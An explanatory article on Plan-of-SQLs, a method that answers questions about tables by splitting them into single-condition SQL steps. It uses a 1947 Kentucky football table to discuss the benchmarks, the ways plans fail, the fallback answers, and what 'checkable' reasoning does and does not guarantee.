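# Answering questions about tables through checkable SQL steps: Plan-of-SQLs and the cost in accuracy

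## Questions about tables and what it means to check an answer

Table question answering, or table QA, is the task of answering an ordinary-language question from a given table. Some questions need only one cell, while others require counting, sorting or arithmetic over many rows. *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 277 papers, also includes judging whether a statement is true or false against a table, since a statement is easy to rephrase as a question.

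Most recent systems rely on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When a model reads a table and answers directly, the user can't see where the answer came from. One remedy is to have the model write database commands and let a database run them, so that a person can inspect the commands and their results. Plan-of-SQLs (POS), which Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering*, extends this approach by splitting a question into small steps and running each as a separate command. Nguyen and colleagues argue that making the process visible in this way reduces accuracy little or not at all.

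### A football table and enough SQL to read it

One of their examples uses the 1947 season of the Kentucky Wildcats, a college football team. Here is the table, with the columns rearranged and the date and season record left out:

| game | result | wildcats_points | opponent | opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loss | 7 | ole miss | 14 |
| 2 | win | 20 | cincinnati | 0 |
| 3 | win | 20 | xavier | 7 |
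| 4 | win | 26 | 9 georgia | 0 |
| 5 | win | 14 | 10 vanderbilt | 0 |
| 6 | win | 7 | michigan state | 6 |
| 7 | loss | 0 | 18 alabama | 13 |
| 8 | win | 15 | west virginia | 6 |
| 9 | win | 36 | evansville | 0 |
| 10 | loss | 6 | tennessee | 13 |

The column names are easy to confuse because `opponent` holds the other team's name and `opponents` holds the points that team scored. The statement to judge is "the wildcats kept the opposing team scoreless in four games". A person would look down the last column, find zeros in games 2, 4, 5 and 9, and judge the statement true.

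SQL is the standard language for selecting, filtering, sorting and counting data in tables. A command that does the finger's work looks like this:

```sql
SELECT game, opponent
FROM table_sql
WHERE opponents = 0;
```

`SELECT` names the columns to show, `FROM` names the table, and `WHERE` sets a condition that a row must meet. The command returns four rows. Matching is literal, so `WHERE opponent = 'georgia'` would return nothing, because the cell reads "9 georgia" (the number looks like a team ranking). The database would not report an error. A query whose condition no row meets returns zero rows, as Runestone Academy's textbook chapter *Data retrieval* explains.

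`ORDER BY` sorts rows, so `ORDER BY wildcats_points DESC` puts the highest score first. Adding `LIMIT 1` keeps only that row, the Evansville game. Without `ORDER BY`, a database may return rows in any order, so "the last game in the table" has no definite meaning in SQL until someone picks a column to sort by.

Two more pieces are enough for the whole statement. `COUNT(*)` gives the number of rows, and `CASE` chooses between outputs according to a test. Nguyen and colleagues print a single command for the football statement. With a name, `verdict`, added for the output column, it is:

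```sql
SELECT CASE WHEN COUNT(*) = 4 THEN 'TRUE' ELSE 'FALSE' END AS verdict
FROM table_sql
WHERE opponents = 0;
```

The query is easiest to read from the bottom. The `WHERE` line keeps the four scoreless games, `COUNT(*)` counts them, and `CASE` returns TRUE because the count is 4. Translating a whole question into one query like this is called Text-to-SQL. Even a query this short depends on how the English is interpreted. Here `= 4` means exactly four games, but "four games" could also mean at least four, which would be written `>= 4`. For a team with five scoreless games, the two versions would give opposite answers.

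### Three benchmarks and what their scores measure

Nguyen and colleagues test POS on three public benchmarks, collections of tables and questions with known answers.

*TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contains about 118,000 statements on more than 16,000 Wikipedia tables, each to be judged true or false. Some paid crowd workers wrote simple statements about a single row, and others were paid more to write harder ones involving counts, averages or superlatives. The workers made false statements by rewriting true ones. Chen and colleagues barred them from just inserting "not" or "never", so that a system could not spot a falsehood from its wording. The precaution worked, since a classifier that saw the statements without the tables scored 50.4% on a small test set, about the same as guessing. Human judges, by majority vote of five, scored 92.1% on the same set. Nguyen and colleagues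 use a cleaned version of that small set, with 2,024 statements, and measure accuracy, the share of statements judged correctly.

The questions in WikiTableQuestions, or WikiTQ, have short answers. Pasupat and Liang (2015) collected its 22,033 questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables for *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, and kept only answers on which at least two workers agreed. One table lists the Summer Olympics by year, city, country and number of nations taking part. "Greece held its last Summer Olympics in which year?" has the answer 2004. "Which years have the most participating countries?" has two answers, 2008 and 2012, with 204 nations each. Pasupat and Liang sorted 200 questions by the operations they required, and only 13.5% could be answered just by finding a cell.

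The test set has 4,344 questions, and a system scores a point when its answer equals the reference answer. Zhou and colleagues point out that strict matching fails "01-01" where the reference has "Jan 1", and that researchers who normalise formats before comparing answers do so in different ways, which makes systems harder to compare. A program could run into this problem with the football table. In the version Nguyen and colleagues give to SQL, the first game's date is 9999-09-20, which is September 20 with a filler year. A query that returned that cell would have found the right date, but strict matching would mark it wrong.

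*FeTaQA* (Nan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of questions that require whole-sentence answers. It covers 10,330 Wikipedia tables, with one question per table and answers averaging 19 words. For example, a system asked how destructive the German submarine U-60 was should reply that it sank three ships totalling 7,561 tons and damaged another of 15,434 tons. Nguyen and colleagues report two scores on the 2,003 test questions, BLEU and ROUGE. Both count the words and word sequences that an answer shares with a human-written reference, so neither measures whether the answer is true. Changing "three ships" to "four ships" in the U-60 answer would make it false but preserve nearly all the overlap. Nan and colleagues knew the measures were limited and also had people rate 100 answers. For their best model, the raters gave high marks for fluency to 94.6% of answers but high marks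 for correctness to only 54.8%. A one-point gain in BLEU is therefore weak evidence that a system reads tables better.

All three have been public for years, and Zhou and colleagues warn that WikiTQ and TabFact may have leaked into language models' training data. If so, scores on them are too high, and probably more so for a model that can answer from memory than for a program that has to compute its answer from the table.

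### Who does the work on the table

Nguyen and colleagues sort table QA systems by what handles the table and what produces the answer. In a model-only system, a language model reads the table and gives the answer, perhaps after writing out its reasoning. In a program-only system, executed code does all the table processing, and its output is the answer. A hybrid system combines the two, most often by using code to shrink the table and then a model to answer from what remains.

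Program-only methods such as Text-to-SQL and POS still use a language model to write the code, so the model has to interpret the question. The code, not the model, then reads the cells and counts the rows.

### Four things that "checkable" can mean

Writers on these systems use "interpretable", "transparent" and "verifiable" more or less interchangeably. The words cover at least four separate properties: the steps are readable, the steps shown are the ones that produced the answer (faithfulness), the database executed each step correctly, and the plan answers the question that was asked. A user who wants to rely on an answer cares most about the last property, which does not follow from any of the others.

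Of these properties, readability is the easiest to confuse with the others. Nguyen and colleagues show an example in which POS labeled a false statement about a golf leaderboard as true. The steps of its plan are in plain English and anyone could follow them, but none of them checks the player's name.

Readable steps need not be faithful either. Nguyen and colleagues also asked a language model to judge the football statement and then explain its verdict. The model went through the ten games one by one, noted the opponents' points in each, and counted four scoreless games. The explanation is clear, but the model wrote it after giving its answer, and nothing ties it to the computation that led to TRUE. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to keep criteria such as readability and faithfulness separate, and to treat faithfulness as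 a matter of degree. Treating it this way suits table QA well, because a system that usually runs its program but sometimes lets the model answer instead is faithful on only some questions.

Executed code has a much stronger claim to faithfulness. Nguyen and colleagues rate POS as 100% faithful because its steps are the operations that produce the answer. But a faithful program can still give a wrong answer. For the question about Greece's last Olympics, Pasupat and Liang show a candidate program that ignores Greece and returns the year in the last row of the whole table. The program is a faithful account of how it reached 2012, but the correct answer is 2004.

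Correct execution is the property that a database can vouch for, and it is narrower than it sounds. *TAHOE* (2026), a paper on Text-to-SQL, separates syntax errors, where the database rejects a command, from semantic errors, where the command runs and returns the wrong data. One of its examples is a query that uses `LIMIT 1` although the user wanted ties included. The Olympics table has just such a tie:

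```sql
SELECT Year
FROM table_sql
ORDER BY Nations DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

This command sorts the Games by number of nations and keeps one row, so it returns 2008 or 2012 but never both. The database executed the command correctly. In another case, from *SQLens* (2025), a query ran without an error but returned 0 when the correct output was 26.

The remaining check is whether the plan matches the question. The database cannot do this because it receives only the SQL, not the question. According to *TAHOE*, finding a semantic error takes either a known right answer or a person who checks. Benchmarks supply known answers, but other uses don't, so a person has to do the checking, or perhaps another model in that person's place. The case for showing steps rests on this need for checking. Readable and faithful steps do not prevent a plan from leaving out a condition, but someone reading them might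 notice the omission. Whether people do notice has to be tested by experiment.

A right answer doesn't prove that the plan was right, either. With the condition `WHERE wildcats_points > 15`, the football command would count the games in which Kentucky scored more than 15 points, which has nothing to do with keeping anyone scoreless. There happen to be four of those games too, so the command would still return TRUE. *NL2SQL-BUGS* (2025), a benchmark of faulty queries, treats this as a separate type of semantic error, in which the result is correct on the data at hand but may be wrong on other data.

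The problem also occurs in practice. Chen and colleagues built a program-only system for TabFact that searched for small programs and picked the most promising one. On a hand-checked sample, the system linked the words of a statement to the right cells 58% of the time, and when it did, the search found the correct program 51% of the time. The system therefore had a correct program to choose in roughly 30% of cases. Its accuracy was about 65%, so it often reached the right verdict with the wrong program, which is not surprising when there are only two possible verdicts. Pasupat and Liang describe the same problem in WikiTQ, where the answer is often a small number and a program can reach it by counting rows that share some irrelevant property. Accuracy on these benchmarks therefore overestimates how often a system's steps are sound, most of all on TabFact.

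Any claim about whether checkable steps reduce accuracy has to specify which method Plan-of-SQLs (POS) is being compared with. Nguyen and colleagues describe POS as on par with existing methods, within one or two points, but those methods are of three different kinds, and POS is more accurate than some and less accurate than others. Comparing POS with the same language model answering freely shows whether writing programs helps or hinders the model. Comparing it with one large SQL query, which is also program-only, shows the effect of splitting the question into steps. A hybrid uses programs too but usually lets the model give the final answer, so if POS were less accurate than a hybrid, the loss would come from not letting the model do that.

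## Splitting the question into single-condition steps

In POS, one call to a language model, the planner, writes the steps in plain English, and separate calls translate them into SQL. Nguyen and colleagues chose English for the plans because language models learn mainly from ordinary text. They also think an English step is easier to follow than the function calls in some earlier systems' plans, such as `simple_query()`.

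The planner's prompt contains worked examples, the table with its caption, the question or statement, and instructions. Each worked example pairs a small table and a question with a finished plan. The prompt ends with a line that introduces the plan, and the model continues by writing the numbered steps.

### What counts as an atomic step

Every step in a POS plan is supposed to be atomic, which Nguyen and colleagues define as a minimal operation that converts easily into one SQL command, with at most one condition and at most one column in that condition. For example, "Select the rows where `opponents` is 0" is atomic. "Select the wins in which Kentucky scored more than 20 points" tests both `result` and `wildcats_points`, so the planner should write it as two steps. With small steps, the model that translates them into SQL is less likely to make a mistake, and a reader has less to check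 at a time.

For the statement "the wildcats kept the opposing team scoreless in four games", the plan has three steps:

1. Sort the table by `opponents`, lowest first.
2. Select the rows where `opponents` is 0.
3. Return TRUE if the number of rows is 4, otherwise return FALSE.

Together, steps 2 and 3 do what the single SQL command in the previous section does. The sort in step 1 is unnecessary because it doesn't change the count.

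The instruction on atomicity asks for steps that are "very atomic and straightforward" and easy to convert into SQL. It doesn't mention conditions or columns, so the model has to pick up the rule from the worked examples. Several of these use a table of tournament players:

| name | hometown | score |
|---|---|---|
| alice | new york | 85 |
| bob | los angeles | 90 |
| charlie | chicago | 75 |
| dave | new york | 88 |
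| eve | los angeles | 92 |

In one example, the statement to check is that Bob and Charlie are both from Chicago. The plan selects the rows where the name is "bob" or "charlie", keeps those where the hometown is Chicago, and returns TRUE if two rows remain. Only Charlie's row remains, so the result is FALSE.

The first step of that plan fits the one-condition rule only loosely because it tests for two names, although SQL can express the test as a single condition, `name IN ('bob', 'charlie')`. The planner could not have split it further, because filters applied in sequence can only narrow a table, which combines their conditions with "and" rather than "or". Selecting Bob's row and then looking for Charlie in the result would leave an empty table.

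The definition also allows steps that Nguyen and colleagues consider too big. Their example of planning without atomicity uses a table of a tennis player's finals, where one step selects the hard-court matches and counts them. That step meets the definition's numerical limits because it has one condition on one column. It is too big only because it performs two operations. A limit of one operation per step would describe the intention better than a limit on conditions.

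### Why the order of steps matters

Each SQL command runs on the table that the previous command produced. The prompt therefore stresses the order of the steps and includes an instruction to handle words such as "highest" and "lowest" by sorting the table before selecting rows.

Some steps can change places freely. Two filters give the same rows in either order, and so do the sort and the filter in the football plan. A step that keeps only the top row is different. Take the statement "the wildcats won their lowest-scoring game", and the same four steps in two orders:

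| Sort first | Filter first |
|---|---|
| 1. Sort by `wildcats_points`, lowest first | 1. Select the rows where `result` is "win" |
| 2. Keep the first row (Alabama: 0 points, a loss) | 2. Sort by `wildcats_points`, lowest first |
| 3. Select the rows where `result` is "win" (none left) | 3. Keep the first row (Michigan State: 7 points, a win) |
| 4. Return TRUE if one row remains: FALSE | 4. Return TRUE if one row remains: TRUE |

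The correct verdict is FALSE. The plan on the right would return TRUE for any team that had won at least once, even though each step is reasonable on its own and runs without an error. Someone checking a plan therefore has to follow the sequence as well as read the steps.

The important choice is when to discard every row but the top one, so sorting first is not a complete rule. To answer "which opponent scored the most points in a Kentucky win?", the plan has to filter for Kentucky wins before it discards the other rows. It then returns Xavier, with 7 points. If it keeps only the top row first, that row is Ole Miss, which beat Kentucky, and the filter then removes it, leaving no rows.

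### Planning everything at once or one step at a time

In its basic form, the planner writes the whole plan from the original table, before any SQL has run. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a version that writes one step, runs it, and then calls the planner again with the previous steps and the latest intermediate table. They compared the two using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

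| Method | TabFact | WikiTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 71.17 | 49.24 |
| POS, whole plan at once | 77.22 | 48.90 |
| POS, one step at a time | 83.45 | 59.32 |

Planning one step at a time added about 6 points on TabFact and 10 on WikiTQ. On WikiTQ, POS did no better than the model answering directly when it planned all the steps at once, so its entire advantage there came from planning one step at a time. The WikiTQ gain is less certain than it appears in the table, because an earlier version of the paper gave the one-step score as 54.95, which would make the gain about 6 points. The other five figures were the same in both versions.

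Nguyen and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that the planner can work from real data. A planner that writes every step in advance has to guess what each intermediate table will contain, and if it guesses a column or value wrongly, later steps fail or give wrong results. The other is that each call's input is shorter, because earlier steps have already removed irrelevant rows and columns, and language models often do worse with long inputs.

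The larger gain on WikiTQ, whose tables are generally longer, fits the idea that shorter inputs help. But the first call still includes the full table, and a step that only sorts, like the first step of the football plan, doesn't shorten the table. Showing the planner the original table alongside each intermediate one would help separate the two explanations, since the planner would see the real data without getting a shorter input.

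The paper's main results probably come from two different ways of planning. GPT-4o-mini scores 82.70 on TabFact and 59.32 on WikiTQ. The WikiTQ score is identical to the one reported for one-step planning, and the TabFact score is within a point, so these results almost certainly come from planning one step at a time, even though the method section describes a planner that writes the whole plan. The main results for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, probably come from whole plans, because they were already in the earlier version of the paper, which treated one-step planning as an exploratory idea and tested it only with GPT-4o-mini.

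When POS plans one step at a time, a user can't read and correct the whole plan before anything runs, because the later steps don't exist yet. The finished explanation has the same form as when the whole plan is written first, so in that respect Nguyen and colleagues are right that planning one step at a time should not make POS less interpretable.

### Which questions can be split

Nguyen and colleagues argue that POS can split any relational question, meaning one that operations such as selecting, sorting and counting can answer. A harder test than the football statement is "how many players scored above the average?", asked of the five tournament players. Their average is 86, and Bob, Dave and Eve beat it, so the answer is 3. Ordinary SQL can do this in one command by putting one query inside another:

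```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM table_sql
WHERE score > (SELECT AVG(score) FROM table_sql);
```

The obvious way to split the question is to compute the average and then select the players who scored above it. This fails, because computing the average produces a table with a single cell, 86, and the next step receives only that table. The players are gone. The plan has to carry the average along as an extra column instead:

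1. Add a column `average` with the mean of `score` in every row.
2. Add a column `difference`, equal to `score` minus `average`.
3. Select the rows where `difference` is greater than 0.
4. Count the rows.

After step 2 the relevant columns look like this:

| name | score | average | difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| alice | 85 | 86 | -1 |
| bob | 90 | 86 | 4 |
| charlie | 75 | 86 | -11 |
| dave | 88 | 86 | 2 |
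| eve | 92 | 86 | 6 |

Step 2 is there only to satisfy the definition of an atomic step, since the condition `score > average` would involve two columns.

Extra columns can also express "or" between conditions on different columns. Suppose someone asks for the games that Kentucky lost or in which it scored more than 30 points. Filtering for losses and then for high scores returns nothing, because Kentucky didn't score more than 30 points in any game it lost. A plan can instead add a column that is 1 for losses and 0 otherwise, another that does the same for high scores, and a third that sums the two. Selecting the rows where the sum is above 0 correctly returns four games, the three losses and the win over Evansville.

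The claim therefore looks sound for questions like these, provided that steps may add columns. The plan then needs more steps, some of which correspond to nothing in the question, and their order matters more. For "how many Los Angeles players scored above the average?", adding the average before selecting the Los Angeles players gives 2, because Bob and Eve both scored above 86. Adding it afterwards gives 1, because those two players average 91 and only Eve scored above that. The question can be read either way, and the position of one step determines which reading the plan follows. Although a correct split exists, the planner may not find it.

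Nguyen and colleagues concede that POS cannot split two kinds of question:

- Requests for free-form text, such as a summary of the football clubs in Saint Petersburg, which need writing and not just a set of rows.
- Questions that need facts from outside the table, such as which university is the oldest when the table has no founding years. They include questions that need several tables, which SQL itself can combine, because POS works on only one.

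They suggest several ways to detect such questions: looking for words like "summarize", treating SQL that fails to run as a warning, or having a model classify the question. Failed SQL would be an unreliable warning, because if the table had no founding years, a planner could still sort the universities by some other column and return the top one, and every command would run.

### How plans go wrong

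Planning mistakes cause most of POS's wrong answers, and in many of the examples that Nguyen and colleagues print, the plan omits a necessary check. One statement about the 1971 African Cup of Champions Clubs credits AS Porto Novo with three points against Victoria Club Mokanda. The plan selects the rows where `team_1` is Porto Novo, then keeps those where `team_2` is Mokanda, and returns TRUE if at least one row remains. This tests only whether the clubs played each other, not the score. One row remains, so POS returns TRUE, even though the score column shows that Porto Novo lost 0 - 3.

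The plan for the golf leaderboard in the previous section went wrong in the same way, by checking a player's country but not the name. Leaving out a filter keeps too many rows, so a test for "at least one row" can pass when it should fail. The extra rows can also make a test for an exact number fail. In another of the paper's examples, a plan that left out the year labeled a true statement false.

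Other errors come from splitting what should have stayed together. A table of long jumps lists a wind reading of 2.0 for both Erick Walder and Bob Beamon, so the statement that they had the same wind is true. POS judged it false with this plan:

1. Select the rows where `athlete` is "erick walder".
2. Select the rows where `athlete` is "bob beamon".
3. Select the rows where the wind is the same for both athletes.
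4. Return TRUE if the number of rows is 1, otherwise return FALSE.

Step 1 keeps only Walder's row, so step 2 finds no row for Beamon and returns an empty table. The plan needed to select both athletes in one step, as the worked example does with Bob and Charlie. It could then have counted the distinct wind readings and returned TRUE if there was only one.

Planning one step at a time might prevent some omissions. A planner given the Porto Novo row before writing the next step is more likely to account for the score. This approach would help less with the long jumpers, because no later step can restore Beamon's row once step 1 has removed it.

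### Later changes to planning

Two more recent systems change how the question is split into steps. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Syllogism-Inspired TableQA*, add a stage before the split, in which the model writes notes, called premises, on how the words of the question relate to the table. In their example, the question is which country had the most cyclists in the top 10, but the table has no country column. Each cyclist's country appears only as a code in parentheses after the name, as in "Paolo Bettini (ITA)". A system that splits the question by its wording alone starts with a sub-question about the cyclists' countries, finds no such column and stops. The premises record that the code in parentheses is the country and that "top 10" means a rank of 10 or less. The sub-questions then refer to those parts of the table, and the system correctly answers Italy.

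The POS planner also has the table in its prompt, so it could make the same connection, but a reader would have to infer it from the steps. Premises put the interpretation in writing, so the reader can compare it with the table. But the sub-questions are bigger than atomic steps. In the cycling example, one of them filters by rank, counts the cyclists from each country and picks the largest count.

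With GPT-3.5, the full system scored 77.89% on WikiTQ and 91.85% on TabFact, 2.89 and 2.03 points above the best earlier language-model system in the comparison. Those scores also reflect checks on the answers and a vote among up to ten of them, so removing the new way of splitting is a better measure of its effect. When Zhang and colleagues did this and kept the checks and the voting, accuracy fell by 5.50 points on WikiTQ and 4.59 on TabFact.

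*Planning for Success* (Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind POS, changed how steps connect. Its system, PLANTA, writes a whole plan in which every step lists the earlier steps it depends on, so step 3 can use the result of step 1 but not step 2. This removes the restriction that caused trouble with the average and the long jumpers. A plan could look up Walder's wind and Beamon's wind separately, then compare them.

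PLANTA passes each step to a language model with suitable tools, such as SQL for searching or simple functions for arithmetic. Another model call, the assessor, can revise the plan or give an answer early. With GPT-4o-mini, PLANTA scored 75.7% on WikiTQ and 90.4% on TabFact, a point or less above the strongest competitor the team ran. These scores are not comparable with those of POS, because Chain-of-Table, an older system that appears in both papers, scores 70.4% on WikiTQ in one and 55.6% in the other with the same model.

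PLANTA's flexibility makes its steps harder to trust than executed SQL. The models that carry out the steps don't always use their tools, and in one example a model added 3, 3 and 1 without one and got 6. In 11.3% of the errors that the team analysed on WikiTQ, the plan executed correctly but the model stated the wrong conclusion.

An experiment by Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues seems to contradict the POS result on planning one step at a time. When they replaced the long-term plan with a planner that made one request at a time, accuracy on 1,000 questions from each benchmark fell from 76.5% to 69.0% on WikiTQ and from 90.0% to 74.0% on TabFact. They attribute the larger drop on TabFact to the assessor, which sometimes gave a verdict of true or false before the system had gathered the evidence. If so, the fault would lie in how the system decides when to stop.

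Stopping too early may not be the whole explanation. When PLANTA ran its original plan to the end, with no assessor to revise it, it still scored 75.0% and 85.3%, well above the one-request version. The difference between the systems probably arises because a bad step does more harm in POS. A badly chosen filter there removes rows that later steps need, so it helps to look at each table before choosing the next step. In PLANTA, later steps can still use earlier results, so planning ahead is less risky and helps the system keep track of every condition in the question.

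Better models should also write better plans, as the team behind POS expects. In PLANTA, with GPT-4o-mini carrying out the steps, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 for planning raised accuracy on 1,000 WikiTQ questions from 72% to 88.5%. With GPT-4o-mini as planner, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 to carry out the steps raised accuracy only from 74% to 79%. But the planning upgrade included the assessor, which can answer the question itself, so some of the 16.5-point gain may come from better answering rather than better plans.

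## Turning each step into SQL, running it, and what happens when it fails

For each English step in the plan, a language model writes one SQL command, and the database engine SQLite runs it. Nguyen and colleagues say they use SQL instead of having the model edit the table itself because the database carries out each operation exactly. They add that each command names the columns and conditions it uses, so the system can trace which cells went into an answer.

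### What the model sees when it writes a command

The translation prompt contains a worked example, the current intermediate table, the data type of each column and the step to translate. It also gives the number of rows in the original table. The worked example has a table of three employees and the step "Select rows where the 'salary' is greater than 100000", which becomes:

```sql
SELECT *
FROM table_sql
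WHERE salary > 100000;
```

The asterisk means "all columns", so the next step still has the whole width of the table to work with.

The prompt requires each command to name any count, sum, maximum or average it computes, so that the next command can refer to the result. Suppose a step counts the scoreless games with `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM table_sql`, which leaves the result unnamed. The output is a table with a single cell, which holds 4. If the next command tests whether `COUNT(*) = 4`, it counts the rows of this new table instead of reading the cell, gets 1, and returns FALSE. If the first command uses `COUNT(*) AS num_games`, the next one can test `num_games = 4` and get the right result.

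The prompt doesn't include the original question, so the model that writes the SQL can't restore a condition that the planner left out, and nothing in the prompt leads it to add one of its own. This keeps the commands close to the plan, but no stage after planning compares the plan with the question.

A user of POS sees the English steps and the tables, but not the SQL. Nguyen and colleagues left the commands out because they tended to overwhelm people in the user studies, and they argue that an atomic step leaves almost no room for the English and the SQL to differ. That is plausible for "Select rows where 'opponents' is 0", but less obvious for "Select rows where the 'wind' is the same for both athletes", a step from the long-jump plan in the previous section that could be translated into several different commands.

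### The football statement, command by command

The statement was "the wildcats kept the opposing team scoreless in four games". Step 1 of the plan sorts the table by the points that the other team scored:

```sql
SELECT *
FROM table_sql
ORDER BY opponents ASC;
```

All ten games are still there. Games 2, 4, 5 and 9, with 0 in the `opponents` column, are now at the top, and the Ole Miss game, with 14, is at the bottom. Step 2 filters this sorted table:

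```sql
SELECT *
FROM table_sql
WHERE opponents = 0;
```

Four rows remain:

| game | result | wildcats_points | opponent | opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | win | 20 | cincinnati | 0 |
| 4 | win | 26 | 9 georgia | 0 |
| 5 | win | 14 | 10 vanderbilt | 0 |
| 9 | win | 36 | evansville | 0 |

Step 3 counts them and gives the verdict:

```sql
SELECT CASE WHEN COUNT(*) = 4 THEN 'TRUE' ELSE 'FALSE' END AS verdict
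FROM table_sql;
```

The count is 4, so the answer is TRUE.

The name `table_sql` always refers to the latest table, so the last command doesn't mention scoreless games. It would return TRUE for any four rows, and it relies on the earlier steps to select the relevant ones.

The sort makes no difference here, but other plans depend on it. Nguyen and colleagues print a plan for the statement that an athlete called Manjeet had the highest rank in a competition. One step sorts the table by rank, and the next selects "row number 1". Because the table is already sorted, a model might well write the second command without an `ORDER BY`. The plan still works in SQLite, which normally returns the rows of a simple table in the order they were inserted. Another database engine need not keep that order, so the same plan might give a different answer there.

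### A plan that leaves out a condition

If the football statement is changed to "the wildcats kept the opposing team scoreless in four games while scoring more than 20 points", the planner might overlook the added condition and write the same three steps as before. The same three commands would then run, the same four rows would remain, and the answer would again be TRUE.

The correct answer is FALSE. Of the four games in the table above, Kentucky scored more than 20 points only against Georgia and Evansville. It scored 14 against Vanderbilt and exactly 20 against Cincinnati, which is not more than 20. The true count is 2, and the plan needed one more command before the count:

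```sql
SELECT *
FROM table_sql
WHERE wildcats_points > 20;
```

Someone who checks this explanation step by step will find nothing wrong. The filter keeps the right rows for its condition, and there are four of them. To catch the mistake, the checker has to list every claim in the statement and look for a step that tests each one. No step uses `wildcats_points`. The last table also contains the evidence, since two of its four rows have 20 points or fewer, but the checker will see it only by reading a column that the plan never uses.

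The planning prompt does tell the model to check every condition except those in the table's caption. The exception is reasonable, because a statement about "the 1947 season" needs no step for the year when the caption says the whole table is from 1947. But it means a checker can't treat every missing condition as an error. In one of the failures that Nguyen and colleagues print, the statement is that wrestling is the sport with the latest date in 2007. The table runs into 2008, and its caption doesn't mention a year. The plan sorts all the dates and keeps the latest row, a softball game from April 2008, so the plan's result is that the statement is false. Wrestling did have the latest date in 2007, so the plan needed a separate step for the year.

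Mismatches between a question and a query that runs are common outside POS too. Mitra, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *GRIPS*, examined the wrong answers of a system that writes one SQL query per question. They used two benchmarks, TempTabQA-C, which has questions about athletes' medals and careers, and BIRD, which has questions about real databases. The system got 484 of 1,958 questions wrong on the first and 153 of 276 on the second. Mitra and colleagues sorted these errors by where each first appeared:

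| Cause of the wrong answer | TempTabQA-C | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| The query used the wrong column, value, filter or table | 53.9% | 64.7% |
| The query found the right data but applied the wrong operation | 43.2% | 32.0% |
| There was no usable query or answer | 2.9% | 3.3% |

The database could have raised an alarm in only the last group, about 14 errors on TempTabQA-C and 5 on BIRD.

Their remedy, also called GRIPS, uses fixed rules to record which words in the question match which columns and values before a model writes the SQL. The better of its two versions was more accurate than the original system in 18 of 20 comparisons, by 11.8 points on average. That version also chooses worked examples to suit each question, so the record accounts for only part of the gain. A record like this would still be useful to a checker. With the football statement, the checker could see whether "more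 than 20 points" has an entry and compare the entries with the plan.

### When a command does not run

The omitted condition causes no error, but other mistakes do, such as referring to a column that the current table no longer has. SQLite then rejects the command, and the next step has no table to work on. When this happens, POS falls back on asking the language model to answer the question directly from the table. Nguyen and colleagues report that SQL could not fully process 3.16% of the TabFact samples and 13.58% of the WikiTQ samples. On the full test sets, that comes to 64 statements and 590 questions.

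Splitting a question into steps makes each SQL command easier to write correctly, but a single failed command can stop the plan. If each command had a 95% chance of running, and the failures were independent, a two-step plan would run to the end about 90% of the time and a four-step plan about 81% of the time. *Chain-of-Query* describes a system that makes SQL easier to write in a different way, by building a query clause by clause, for example the `WHERE` part separately from the `ORDER BY` part. It produced invalid SQL significantly less often than the systems it was compared with.

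The fallback conflicts with the strongest claim Nguyen and colleagues make for POS, that it "guarantees 100% faithfulness". They also claim that no reasoning step is hidden, and because of these guarantees they chose not to measure faithfulness in their experiments. They make an exception for FeTaQA, where a language model writes the final sentence. But a language model also writes the fallback answers on TabFact and WikiTQ, and any SQL that ran before the failure did not produce those answers.

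The claim holds for answers that come from SQL, which are about 97% of answers on TabFact and 86% on WikiTQ. Roughly one WikiTQ answer in seven therefore has no faithful explanation. The system could easily label these answers, since it has to detect the failed command before it can fall back. Without a label, a user might trust an ordinary model answer as much as one produced by executed steps.

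### How often SQL alone gets the right answer

Nguyen and colleagues divided all of POS's wrong answers into two groups. A fallback error is a wrong answer from the language model after a command failed. Every other wrong answer counts as a planning error:

| Benchmark and type of error | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| TabFact, planning | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| TabFact, fallback | 10.3% | 4.6% |
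| WikiTQ, planning | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| WikiTQ, fallback | 29.3% | 24.5% |

They conclude that planning is the main bottleneck and report finding no case in which the translation stage wrote an incorrect query. The second finding doesn't count the invalid commands that trigger the fallback. The translation stage writes those too, so it has a part in up to a quarter of the WikiTQ errors with GPT-4o-mini. The errors attributed to planning include every wrong answer for which all the commands ran, even when the plan was reasonable and the table was badly formatted.

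With these figures it is possible to estimate something that the paper doesn't report, which is how many questions POS answers correctly without the fallback. With GPT-4o-mini, POS gets 59.32% of WikiTQ questions right and 40.68% wrong. Fallback errors are 24.5% of the wrong answers, or 10.0% of all questions. If the fallback handles 13.58% of questions and gets 10.0% wrong, it gets the remaining 3.6% right. That leaves 55.7% that SQL answered correctly by itself. The same calculation for TabFact starts from an accuracy of 82.70% and gives 80.3%:

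| Estimated share of all questions | TabFact | WikiTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right, from SQL alone | 80.3% | 55.7% |
| Right, from the fallback | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong, though every command ran | 16.5% | 30.7% |
| Wrong, from the fallback | 0.8% | 10.0% |

The estimate assumes that the fallback rates are for GPT-4o-mini, which is uncertain. The same rates appear in an earlier version of the paper, where GPT-3.5 was the default model, but they fit that model's errors badly. With GPT-3.5, POS got 45.2% of WikiTQ questions wrong, and 29.3% of those errors, or 13.2% of all questions, came from the fallback. If the rates were for GPT-3.5, the fallback would have been right on only about one in forty of the questions it handled, which is hard to believe of a model that could see the whole table.

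A second estimate does not use the reported rates. It assumes that the fallback is as accurate as GPT-4o-mini answering WikiTQ questions directly, which is 49.24%. To produce the observed number of errors, the fallback would then have to handle nearly 20% of questions, and SQL alone would correctly answer only about 50% of all questions. The tables on which SQL fails are probably harder than average for a model too, so the truth may be closer to the first estimate. For TabFact, the two estimates agree to within half a percentage point, so it is fairly safe to say that SQL alone gets about 80% right. For WikiTQ, the figure could be from about 50% to 56%.

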